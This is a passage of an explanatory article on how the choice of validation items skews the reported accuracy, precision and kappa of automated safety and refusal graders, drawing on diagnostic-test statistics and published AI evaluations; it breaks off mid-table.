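# How the choice of validation items inflates the apparent accuracy of automated safety graders

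## What it means to validate a safety grader

A safety grader is an automated system that labels a language model's responses as harmful or harmless, or as refusal or compliance. AI developers and academic researchers run graders over thousands of responses and publish how often a model helped with a harmful request, how often it refused a harmless one, and how often an attack on it succeeded. People trust these rates largely because the grader was first checked against human labels on a smaller set of responses and mostly agreed with them. That agreement depends both on how good the grader is and on which responses were checked, and the choice of responses alone can make a grader look much better or worse. Medical researchers know this problem well from diagnostic tests, where a scan can look more or less accurate depending on which patients are in the study.

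### What graders do, and why people do not do it instead

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three kinds of refusal grader: a keyword search for stock phrases, a classifier trained to detect refusals, and a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict (an "LLM judge"). Trained classifiers and LLM judges are also used to grade harm.

Large developers feature graded rates prominently in their safety documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, for the model without a system prompt. It reports an over-refusal rate of 0% on benign requests. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that "a Claude grader" scored a political even-handedness test, including refusals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card describes "policy graders" that check responses to jailbreaks,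 which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores directly with those in older cards, partly because the graders have changed.

Most projects produce too many responses for people to label them all. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on 631 prompts, producing about 20,000 responses, and people labelled 200 of them. GPT-4o was the most accurate grader the study tried, matching the human labels on 94.0% of the 200, but every call costs money, so the study used a smaller model that runs on a single graphics card. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran about 11,700 test conversations and single requests and drew 170 responses for human labelling.

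Those few hundred responses are the validation set, and the human label that researchers treat as the truth is the reference label. The target population is everything the grader will label in the evaluation itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a fairly typical validation of GPT-4o-mini, the grader it used for every harm rate. The researchers drew 100 responses that the grader had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing the grader's labels, then settled their disagreements. The grader matched 93% of the settled labels.

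### The two-by-two table

A figure like 93% combines four counts into one number. In this case the researchers also reported the direction of the errors, so a reader can recover all four counts. A response counts as "flagged" when the grader labels it harmful.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 true positives (TP) | 1 false alarm (FP) | 100 |
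| Not flagged | 13 misses (FN) | 87 true negatives (TN) | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The basic statistics are all ratios of these cells.

| Statistic | Formula | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags | 88% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of truly harmless responses that it leaves unflagged | 99% |
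| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged responses that are truly harmful | 99% |
| Accuracy (raw agreement) | (TP + TN) / all | share of responses on which grader and people agree | 93% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | share of responses that are truly harmful | 56% |

These values describe the 200 chosen responses. The researchers made half of them flagged responses to avoid a sample full of safe ones, so the 56% and the 88% may not hold for the responses behind their results.

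Overall accuracy can hide a grader's failure on one class of responses. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a grader that searched for refusal phrases was 68% accurate on 50 responses. It correctly classified every response that complied with the request but only 36% of the refusals.

A grader can also agree closely with human labels and still produce a badly skewed rate. The grader in *Reading Scene States* (2026) agreed with the majority of three annotators on 92% of 50 responses. The attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that produced a harmful response) was 80% according to the human labels and 72% according to the grader. These figures imply that all four disagreements were harmful responses the grader missed. Because the errors were all in the same direction, they did not cancel out, and the grader underestimated the rate by eight percentage points on the responses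 used to validate it.

Error rates can also mislead when they use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% for its grader and says that it misses 1 in 10 violations. But 9.6% is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses in the validation set, including the harmless ones. The published figures imply that 195 responses were harmful, so the grader missed 13% of them. The reported false positive rate of 3.7% has the same flaw. It represents 10 false alarms, which is 13% of the 75 harmless responses, so the paper's description of the grader as "rarely too strict" seems generous.

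One more statistic, Cohen's kappa, tries to deal with agreement that comes cheaply. If 5% of responses are harmful, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time. Kappa removes the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains "chance" with coins. Imagine that each labeller ignores the response and tosses an unfair coin, weighted to give that labeller's usual share of "harmful" labels. The two coins then agree this often:

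chance agreement = (share flagged × share harmful) + (share unflagged × share harmless)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The grader that never flags anything scores 0, since its observed and chance agreement are both 95%. GPT-4o-mini scores 0.86 on the 200 responses above. Kappa depends on the share of harmful responses in a set, so kappas from sets with different shares are not directly comparable.

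Kappa is still useful for comparing graders on a shared set of responses. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three trained safety classifiers this way. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the other two pairs, both involving ShieldGemma, had kappas of only 0.47 and 0.48. Graders that disagree this much cannot all be close to human judgement, so a researcher who picks one without checking it risks choosing an inaccurate one.

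### From patients to responses

Most of this vocabulary comes from studies of medical tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the main terms, and almost all of them have a direct equivalent for graders.

| Diagnostic study | Validation of a grader |
|---|---|
| Patient | Response |
| Index test (the test under evaluation) | Grader |
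| Target condition | Harmfulness, or refusal |
| Reference standard | Human label |
| Positive test result | Flag |
| Prevalence | Base rate |
| Patients who will take the test in practice | Target population |

The reference standard is the weakest match. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing the condition, and reserve the term "gold standard" for an error-free one. Human labels for harm fall short of error-free. When two people in the *MUSE* study judged the same 50 responses, their agreement on which ones fully complied had a kappa of only 0.56.

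Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that the sensitivity and specificity of medical tests "are not fixed test properties", because the errors vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A safety grader's sensitivity likewise depends on the responses it grades, so a reported sensitivity is incomplete without a description of those responses.

Which class counts as "positive" is a convention. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies sensitivity and specificity to language-model judges with "correct answer" as the positive class. For a harm grader the positive class is harmful. For a refusal grader it is refusal, so sensitivity is the share of refusals that the grader recognises. When a harm grader misses a harmful response, the evaluated model looks safer, but when a refusal grader misses a refusal, it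 counts the response as compliance, which makes the model look more dangerous if the request was harmful. Keyword matching in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had a precision of 93.0% but missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones, so by itself it would have overstated compliance considerably.

The positive class can also be the majority. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), 86% of 500 randomly sampled items were refusals. A grader that labelled every item a refusal would have had 86% accuracy on that sample.

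### An invented evaluation

An invented example is easier to reason with than a real validation study, which never gives the true label of every response in the target population. Suppose a grader labels 10,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful. This 5% base rate is realistic, because about 5% of responses in the Claude Fable 5.1 figure above did not count as harmless. Some of the harmful responses are blatant and some are subtle. Most of the harmless ones are plain refusals, but 1,000 are borderline, such as frank discussions of a dangerous subject that give no usable help.

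| Group | Responses | Share flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blatant | 300 | 95% | 285 | 15 |
| Harmful, subtle | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, plain refusal | 8,500 | 1% | 85 | 8,415 |
| Harmless, borderline | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.7% | 670 | 9,330 |

Adding up the harmful rows gives 385 true positives and 115 misses. The harmless rows give 285 false alarms and 9,215 true negatives. From these:

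- Sensitivity is 385 / 500 = 77%.
- Specificity is 9,215 / 9,500 = 97%.
- Precision is 385 / 670 = 57%.
- Accuracy is (385 + 9,215) / 10,000 = 96%.
- Chance agreement is 0.067 × 0.05 + 0.933 × 0.95 = 0.890, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.890) / (1 − 0.890) = 0.64.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives an equivalent formula for kappa that works directly on counts, which is handy for checking published tables:

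κ = 2 × (TP × TN − FP × FN) / (harmful × unflagged + harmless × flagged)

It gives 0.64 here as well.

A paper could truthfully describe this grader as 96% accurate, even though it misses nearly a quarter of the harmful responses and 43% of its flags are wrong. It reports a harm rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 5%, because its false alarms outnumber its misses by 170. Wang and colleagues found a similar combination when they reweighted their validation set to match their evaluation. Their grader separated full compliance from everything else with an accuracy of 0.98 but a precision of 0.58.

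The grader's 77% sensitivity is a weighted average of 95% on 300 blatant cases and 50% on 200 subtle ones, so a different mix of cases would give a different figure.

### What goes into the validation set

Nobody will label all 10,000 responses, so whoever assembles a validation set has to decide how many items of each class to include, which items represent each class, and which items get a reference label. Researchers make these decisions in very different ways, usually for sensible reasons.

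The simplest way to decide how many harmful and harmless items to include is to draw items at random and accept the resulting mix. For *DailySafe* (2026), people checked 300 interactions drawn at random from the main evaluation, and the grader, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with them on safety in 89.7%. But when harmful responses are rare, a random draw contains few of them. In the invented population, 200 random responses would include about 10 harmful ones, perhaps four of them subtle, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Wang and colleagues expected a random sample to be "dominated by refusals", so they deliberately took extra responses from the rare classes. If this oversampling changes only the number of harmful and harmless items, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but accuracy, precision and kappa change. In practice it usually changes more than that, because the true class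 is unknown before labelling and researchers tend to balance their sets by the grader's verdict instead, as they did in both *MUSE* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

The choice of items within a class affects sensitivity and specificity themselves. The invented grader's sensitivity would be 95% on a validation set whose harmful items were all blatant and 50% on one where they were all subtle. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, and Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, trace it to studies that cover only a limited part of the range of patients. Researchers can select easy items unintentionally. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that WildGuard agreed with people on 96.3% of responses, but this counts only responses on which the human annotators agreed with each other, which probably removes many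 of the hardest ones. Selection can also work against the grader. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers drew 100 responses mainly from the groups where they expected grader errors, found 91.0% agreement, and called the figure conservative. It may be, but they also left out 11 responses on which their two graders disagreed, which would tend to raise the agreement.

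In partial verification, only some responses get a reference label, and the grader's verdict determines which ones. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a filter flagged 67 responses in the main dataset as refusals, and a hand check of all 67 confirmed 63, a precision of 94%. The check could not measure sensitivity because it left out any refusals the filter missed. The same audit of the invented grader would cover its 670 flags and correctly put its precision at 57%, but it would find none of the 115 misses, which would be among the 9,330 responses left unread.

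## How the share of harmful items changes agreement, precision and kappa

The simplest kind of selection changes only how many harmful and harmless items a validation set contains. Suppose someone could sort the 10,000 invented responses by true label, then draw 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones at random. Each class keeps its mix of easy and hard cases, so the grader still flags 77% of the harmful items and leaves 97% of the harmless ones unflagged.

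| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 97 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy, precision and kappa all move. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the size of each class. If p is the share of harmful items,

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

The grader is correct on 77% of harmful items and 97% of harmless ones. In the full population, 5% of items are harmful, so accuracy is 0.05 × 77% + 0.95 × 97% = 96%. In the balanced set, half are harmful, so accuracy is (77% + 97%) / 2 = 87%. The same grader scores lower on the balanced set because more of the items are harmful, and it gets those wrong more often.

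Precision is easier to follow as a ratio of correct flags to false alarms:

correct flags per false alarm = (harmful items / harmless items) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The grader flags 77% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones in both sets, and the ratio of these rates is about 25.7. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, it therefore makes 25.7 correct flags for every false alarm, a precision of 96%. The population has 19 harmless responses for every harmful one, so the ratio falls to 25.7 / 19 = 1.35 and precision falls to 57%. Someone who applied the 96% figure to the real evaluation would expect about 25 of its 670 flags to be wrong, but 285 are.

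Kappa rises in the balanced set because chance agreement falls. In the population, labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree 89% of the time. The grader exceeds that by 7 of a possible 11 points, for a kappa of 0.64. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, and the grader exceeds it by 37 of a possible 50 points, for a kappa of 0.74. When the two classes are the same size, kappa equals sensitivity + specificity − 1.

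The same arithmetic works for any share of harmful items. The third column below shows the accuracy of a "constant grader", which gives every response the more common label.

| Share harmful | Accuracy | Constant grader's accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 99% | 21% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 96% | 95% | 57% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 87% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 96% | 0.74 |
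| 80% | 81% | 80% | 99% | 0.55 |

Two papers could report kappas of 0.31 and 0.77 for this grader if the first used a test set with 1% harmful items and the second used one with 20%. Kappa peaks at 0.78 when just over a quarter of the items are harmful. If the grader were equally accurate on harmful and harmless items, the peak would be at exactly half.

### The kappa paradox

Medical statisticians have argued about this behaviour for decades. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) traces the argument to two 1990 papers in which Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes.

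Raters can agree often and still get a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala show this with tables of 100 cases. In one table the raters agree on 85 cases, each says "yes" about half the time, and kappa is 0.70. In another they also agree on 85 cases, but each says "yes" to 85 or 90 of the 100, and kappa is only 0.32. In a third table agreement reaches 90%, but kappa is slightly negative because the raters never agree on "no". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with data on 60 eyes. Two examiners agreed on 53 of them, 52 times on "yes" and once on "no", for a kappa of 0.18. Splitting the 53 agreements into 27 and 26 raised kappa to 0.77.

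These demonstrations hold agreement fixed, but balancing a real validation set usually changes agreement too. In the invented example, one of the two statistics rises while the other falls.

It is debatable whether a low kappa in such cases is a fault. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94%), but a close relative of kappa is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive. But all 118 agreements are on the common label. If that label were "harmless", the grader and the human would have called seven responses harmful between them and agreed on none of the seven. A score near zero seems about right for a safety grader with that record.

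The second paradox, which is a bigger problem for graders, is that kappa can be higher at the same level of agreement when the two raters use the labels at different rates. The invented grader makes 400 errors, of which 285 are false alarms and 115 are misses. Suppose another grader made 200 of each. Its errors would cancel and it would report the true harm rate of 5%, but its kappa would be only 0.58. A third grader with 400 false alarms and no misses would report a harm rate of 9% and have a kappa of 0.69. Kappa is therefore a poor basis for choosing a grader to estimate a harm rate.

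Kappa is also a poor measure of sensitivity when harm is rare. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) points out that kappa then mostly reflects consistency on the most common class. In the invented population, raising specificity from 97% to 99% would lift kappa from 0.64 to 0.77, while raising sensitivity from 77% to 97% would lift it only to 0.75.

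Erdmann and colleagues give a medical example, a published kappa of 0.50 for doctors detecting a certain chest sign. They show that this value is consistent with a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 93% and a sample in which 10% of patients have the sign. If only 1% of the target population has it, the same doctors would have a kappa of 0.10 with unchanged error rates. They also calculate that two independent readings of a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity have a kappa of 0.14 when 1% of patients are ill. A common verbal scale calls any kappa under 0.40 "poor", which would be a misleading label for such an accurate test.

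### Proposed replacements for kappa

Statisticians have proposed several statistics that avoid the first paradox. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) treats chance agreement as 50% however the labels are distributed. As Shankar and Bangdiwala note, it depends on observed agreement alone. PABAK is therefore raw accuracy on a different scale and has all the same flaws.

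Gwet's alternative, called AC1, keeps kappa's formula but changes the definition of chance. Gwet assumes that raters label most cases with certainty and guess on the rest by tossing a fair coin, so that guesses agree half the time. The share of guesses is unknown. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' shares of positive labels. This is 100% when the labels are evenly split and approaches zero when nearly all of them are the same. Half of it gives

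chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that this expression is also the rate at which two independent raters with the same share of positive labels would *disagree*. They find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, for a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though lopsided labels make agreement easier to reach. In one of their examples, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible given those shares. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

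Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another statistic, B, which compares the squared counts of agreements with what the row and column totals would allow:

B = (TP² + TN²) / (flagged × harmful + unflagged × harmless)

Feinstein and Cicchetti's solution was to report agreement on positives and on negatives separately. Positive agreement is 2 × TP / (flagged + harmful), which is called the F1 score in machine learning.

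A useful test for all of these is a grader that never flags anything. The table sets it beside the invented grader.

| Statistic | Invented grader, population | Invented grader, balanced set | Never flags, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 87% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Positive agreement | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0 |

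PABAK, AC1 and B are nearly the same for a grader that finds 77% of harmful responses as for one that finds none. They may suit studies in which both labels matter equally, but they are poor choices for validating a safety grader when harm is rare. Kappa and positive agreement do distinguish the two graders, though both still change with the share of harmful items. Vach and Gerke argue that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, since any reasonable measure has to depend on how common each label is. That seems right to me, but it is also a reason to publish the four counts, so that readers can compute whichever statistic they like.

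### What a constant answer would score

The constant grader's agreement is worth computing for any published agreement figure, because it requires only the share of the most common reference label. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, reports this baseline beside every result. Reynolds ran 18 prompts through three small models and had a language model grade the 54 responses on several questions. Reynolds also wrote the prompts and supplied the reference labels.

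| Question | Agreement | Constant grader | Kappa | Rarer labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model do the task? | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Did it comply with policy? | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Was there a safety risk? | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risky responses |
| Did it refuse? | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |

On safety risk, the grader did worse than a rule that calls every response safe, and it mislabeled all 11 risky responses. On refusals, it scored 98.1%, but it labeled only one more response correctly than a rule that gives every response the same label. The kappa of 0.79 depends on only two refusals.

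The conditions favoured the grader, which saw a description of the expected behaviour for each prompt and was one of the three models under test. Reynolds therefore repeated the exercise with two other graders and without the description. The best of them, Mistral Small, reached 77.8% on task success, well above the constant grader's baseline of 66.7%. It never used the label "partial success", so it missed all 11 of those cases too. A grader can therefore beat the baseline while ignoring a rare class completely.

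The study used only 18 prompts and one labeller, so it provides little evidence about graders in general. Reynolds resampled the prompts to get 95% intervals for kappa, and the interval for safety risk runs from −0.09 to 0.33.

### MUSE: a validation set balanced by the grader's own labels

Wang and colleagues balanced their set by the grader's labels, which has a different effect from balancing by true class. Their grader, GPT-5.2, sorts responses into five levels. A content filter prevented it from grading 30 of the 170 responses they drew. Of the other 140, it had labelled 50 as full compliance, 50 as partial compliance, 26 as indirect refusal, 12 as direct refusal and 2 as no usable response.

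Across all five levels the grader matched the human label on 66.4% of these responses, with a kappa of 0.55. The strict attack success rate depends only on the line between full compliance and everything else. The published precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.94 imply these counts:

| | Human label: full compliance | Human label: anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: full compliance | 29 | 21 | 50 |
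| Grader: anything else | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 31 | 109 | 140 |

Wang and colleagues reweighted the five groups to match how often the grader used each label in the evaluation. This raised accuracy from 84% to 98% and kappa from 0.61 to 0.67, but precision stayed at 58%.

Reweighting could not change precision, because precision depends only on the responses that the grader labelled as full compliance, and all 50 of those belong to one group. Reweighting multiplies them all by the same weight w, which cancels: 29w / 50w = 0.58. Accuracy could change because it combines all the groups. The full-compliance group contains 21 of the 23 errors and makes up 36% of the sample, but the reweighted figures imply that it makes up only about 3–5% of the evaluation.

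Recall also combines groups, so reweighting should have changed it too. Reweighting shrinks the group that contains the 29 hits and increases the combined share of the groups that contain the two misses. An accuracy of 0.98, a kappa of 0.67 and a precision of 0.58 are consistent only with a recall a little over 0.8. The published recall of 0.94 describes the sample and probably overstates the grader's recall.

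In the evaluation, people would downgrade about two in five of the responses that the grader calls full compliance. Some of this disagreement arises because the category is blurry, and the human labellers often disagreed about it too. Wang and colleagues sensibly put more weight on a softer success rate that also counts partial compliance. When partial and full compliance were counted together, the grader's kappa was 0.57, or 0.63 after reweighting, with an accuracy of 0.89.

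They also compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard to check that GPT-5.2's labels were not specific to one model family. The results look very different in the two settings.

| Responses | Counted as harmful by GPT-5.2 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,175 single-turn | Full compliance only | 98.3% | 0.65 |
| 1,175 single-turn | Full or partial compliance | 97.3% | 0.56 |
| 290 multi-turn | Full compliance only | 62.1% | 0.28 |
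| 290 multi-turn | Full or partial compliance | 77.9% | 0.53 |

The 98.3% single-turn agreement, which Wang and colleagues take as substantial support for their grader, is weak evidence by itself. GPT-5.2 labeled only about 3% of these responses as full compliance, so labeling every response harmless would have matched it about 97% of the time. The published figures also imply that WildGuard flagged only about half of the responses that GPT-5.2 labeled as full compliance.

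In the multi-turn sample, GPT-5.2 labelled 35% of responses as full compliance, so labelling every response "harmless" would have matched GPT-5.2 65% of the time, more often than WildGuard did. WildGuard flagged about 80% of the responses GPT-5.2 labelled as full compliance, a much better rate than on single-turn responses. Most of the disagreement came from responses that WildGuard flagged but GPT-5.2 did not label as full compliance. WildGuard tends to count partial compliance as harmful, and about a third of the multi-turn sample was partial compliance, compared with roughly 1% of single-turn responses. Much of the drop in agreement from 98.3% to 62.1% is therefore due to the different mix of responses in the two samples, not simply to WildGuard failing on multi-turn attacks.

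### The case for balanced sets

Erdmann and colleagues call a representative sample essential and criticise papers that recommend balanced ones. Their objection is sound when researchers report accuracy or kappa from a balanced set without adjustment. But when harm is rare, a random sample contains few harmful items, so the estimate of sensitivity is very uncertain.

The 95% margin of error for sensitivity is approximately 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n), where s is the sensitivity and n is the number of harmful items. A random draw of 200 responses contains about 10 harmful ones, so a sensitivity of 77% has a margin of 26 points, which is too wide to reliably tell a good grader from a coin toss. A balanced set of 200, with 100 harmful items, cuts that margin to 8 points but raises the margin for specificity from 2.4 points to 3.3. Random sampling would take about 2,000 labels to find 100 harmful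 items.

A reader who knows the base rate can also convert the results back to population figures. Putting 77%, 97% and a base rate of 5% into the formulas above gives an accuracy of 96%, a precision of 57% and a kappa of 0.64. This works only if the items within each class are representative of that class, or if known sampling weights can correct for the difference.

Even then, the converted precision is fragile because it depends on the specificity, which was estimated from three false alarms among the 100 harmless items in the balanced set. If the sample had happened to include one false alarm, the same conversion would have given a precision of 80%, and with six, 40%.

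## How choosing clear-cut cases raises accuracy: the clinical evidence

Medical researchers learned that it matters which cases represent each class after some diagnostic tests looked excellent in early studies and then disappointed in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why. They found that studies covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and that researchers did not keep the test result and the diagnosis independent of each other. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection. They thought that avoiding these faults might have prevented the early optimism about both tests. The "spectrum" in their title is the range of cases,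 and later writers turned it into the term "spectrum bias".

### Sensitivity and specificity as weighted averages

Spectrum bias follows from simple arithmetic. A grader's sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities on each kind of harmful response, weighted by how common each kind is:

sensitivity = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first subgroup's share of the harmful responses, and s₁ is the share of that subgroup that the grader flags. Specificity is a similar weighted average over the kinds of harmless response. The invented grader's 77% sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%. Its 97% specificity is 0.895 × 99% + 0.105 × 80%, since 89.5% of the harmless responses are plain refusals and 10.5% are borderline.

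Whoever picks the validation items decides how much weight subtle and blatant cases get. Moving ten percentage points of the harmful class from subtle to blatant raises the same grader's sensitivity by 4.5 points. The table shows five validation sets, each with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. The last column gives the precision a reader would predict for the full evaluation from the set's sensitivity and specificity and the correct base rate of 5%.

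| Harmful items | Harmless items | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Kappa | Predicted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mix | Typical mix | 77% | 97% | 87% | 0.74 | 57% |
| All blatant | All plain refusals | 95% | 99% | 97% | 0.94 | 83% |
| All subtle | All borderline | 50% | 80% | 65% | 0.30 | 12% |
| All blatant | All borderline | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 20% |
| All subtle | All plain refusals | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 0.49 | 72% |

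The same grader is 97% accurate on the clear-cut set and 65% accurate on the hard one. Knowing the base rate does not help a reader much in estimating precision, because the predictions range from 12% to 83% when the true figure is 57%.

On the set of blatant harms and borderline harmless responses, the grader's accuracy and kappa are almost the same as on the typical mix, but its sensitivity is 18 points too high and its specificity is 17 points too low. A plausible overall accuracy is therefore not evidence that the items were representative.

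### Studies with two gates

Clear-cut cases often get into medical studies because of how researchers recruit patients. In a single-gate study, everyone with certain symptoms enters, takes the test and then gets the reference standard. In a two-gate study, researchers recruit people with the disease under one set of criteria and people without it under another. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2005) uses "gate" for each set of criteria. Many researchers call two-gate studies case-control studies.

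Two-gate studies start with people whose diagnosis is already known and often more obvious than a new patient's would be. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes the extreme version as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". The first group inflates sensitivity and the second inflates specificity.

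Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another report, based on the general population, gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first report implies that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second implies 50%. This difference could change the decision to prescribe antibiotics.

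Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which excluding a small group of hard cases would have raised a test's specificity from 76% to about 82%. The study evaluated a blood test for acute heart failure and included 842 emergency patients who were short of breath for other reasons. Of these, 72 (9%) had a chronic heart condition that also tends to raise the level of the substance the test measures, and the test wrongly flagged most of them. These patients belonged in the study because emergency doctors will use the test on patients like them.

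Researchers can produce the same effect by dropping unclear results. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, all using the same reference standard. Two studies with a combined 146 patients enrolled whichever patients were convenient and may have left out ambiguous scans. They found a sensitivity of 100% and a pooled specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the operator to give a verdict on every scan. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. The operators and patients may also have differed between studies, so Kohn and colleagues say only that the exclusions could explain the gap.

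Researchers can recruit the two classes separately without picking easy cases. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients suspected of having a deep vein clot. They drew samples of patients with and without clots from this group, at ratios from 1:1 to 1:4. Because all the patients had entered the study on the same criterion, the draws changed the ratio of the classes without favouring the obvious cases in either. The balanced set in the first row of the table works in the same way.

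Rutjes and colleagues consider comparisons of extreme cases potentially helpful early in a test's development, though they want later studies to mimic the conditions of practice. A safety grader that cannot separate blatant harms from plain refusals, for instance, is not worth testing further. Kohn and colleagues add that a bad result from a favourable sample is informative. A test with low specificity among healthy medical students will have a serious problem with false positives among real patients. A good result from the same sample would be much less informative.

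### The diagnostic odds ratio

To measure how much study design matters, researchers need to compare results across very different tests. Most of the evidence uses the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the four cells of the two-by-two table into one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the same odds among people without it. A ratio of 1 means the test is useless, and higher values are better. The ratio does not depend on the base rate, so the invented grader scores 108 in both the full population and the balanced set with a typical mix. It scores 1,881 on the clear-cut set and 4 on the hard set.

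The relative diagnostic odds ratio compares the accuracy reported by studies that have a particular design feature with that reported by studies of the same test that do not. A value above 1 means that reported accuracy is higher in studies with the feature. For example, if a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% and a design feature changes both equally, both would appear to be 83% at a relative ratio of 1.5, 87% at a ratio of 3, and 90% at a ratio of 5.

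Pavlou and colleagues warn that the relative ratio can stay close to 1 when a bias moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. This can be misleading, as the invented grader shows. With subtle harms and plain refusals, its sensitivity falls from 77% to 50% and its specificity rises from 97% to 99%, but its diagnostic odds ratio barely changes, from 108 to 99.

### How large the effect is in medical studies

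Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, made the first large attempt to measure these effects. They used a regression model on 218 test evaluations, from 184 studies in published meta-analyses, to relate each study's design to the accuracy it reported. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria. Studies that compared patients with a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of a normal clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A difference of that size would raise the accuracy of the 80% test above to about 87%.

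Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 new studies from 31 meta-analyses. They also separated studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls from other two-gate studies, which avoided these extremes. The last column below shows each estimate applied to the 80% test.

| Design feature | Studies | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | 80% would look like |
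|---|---|---|---|
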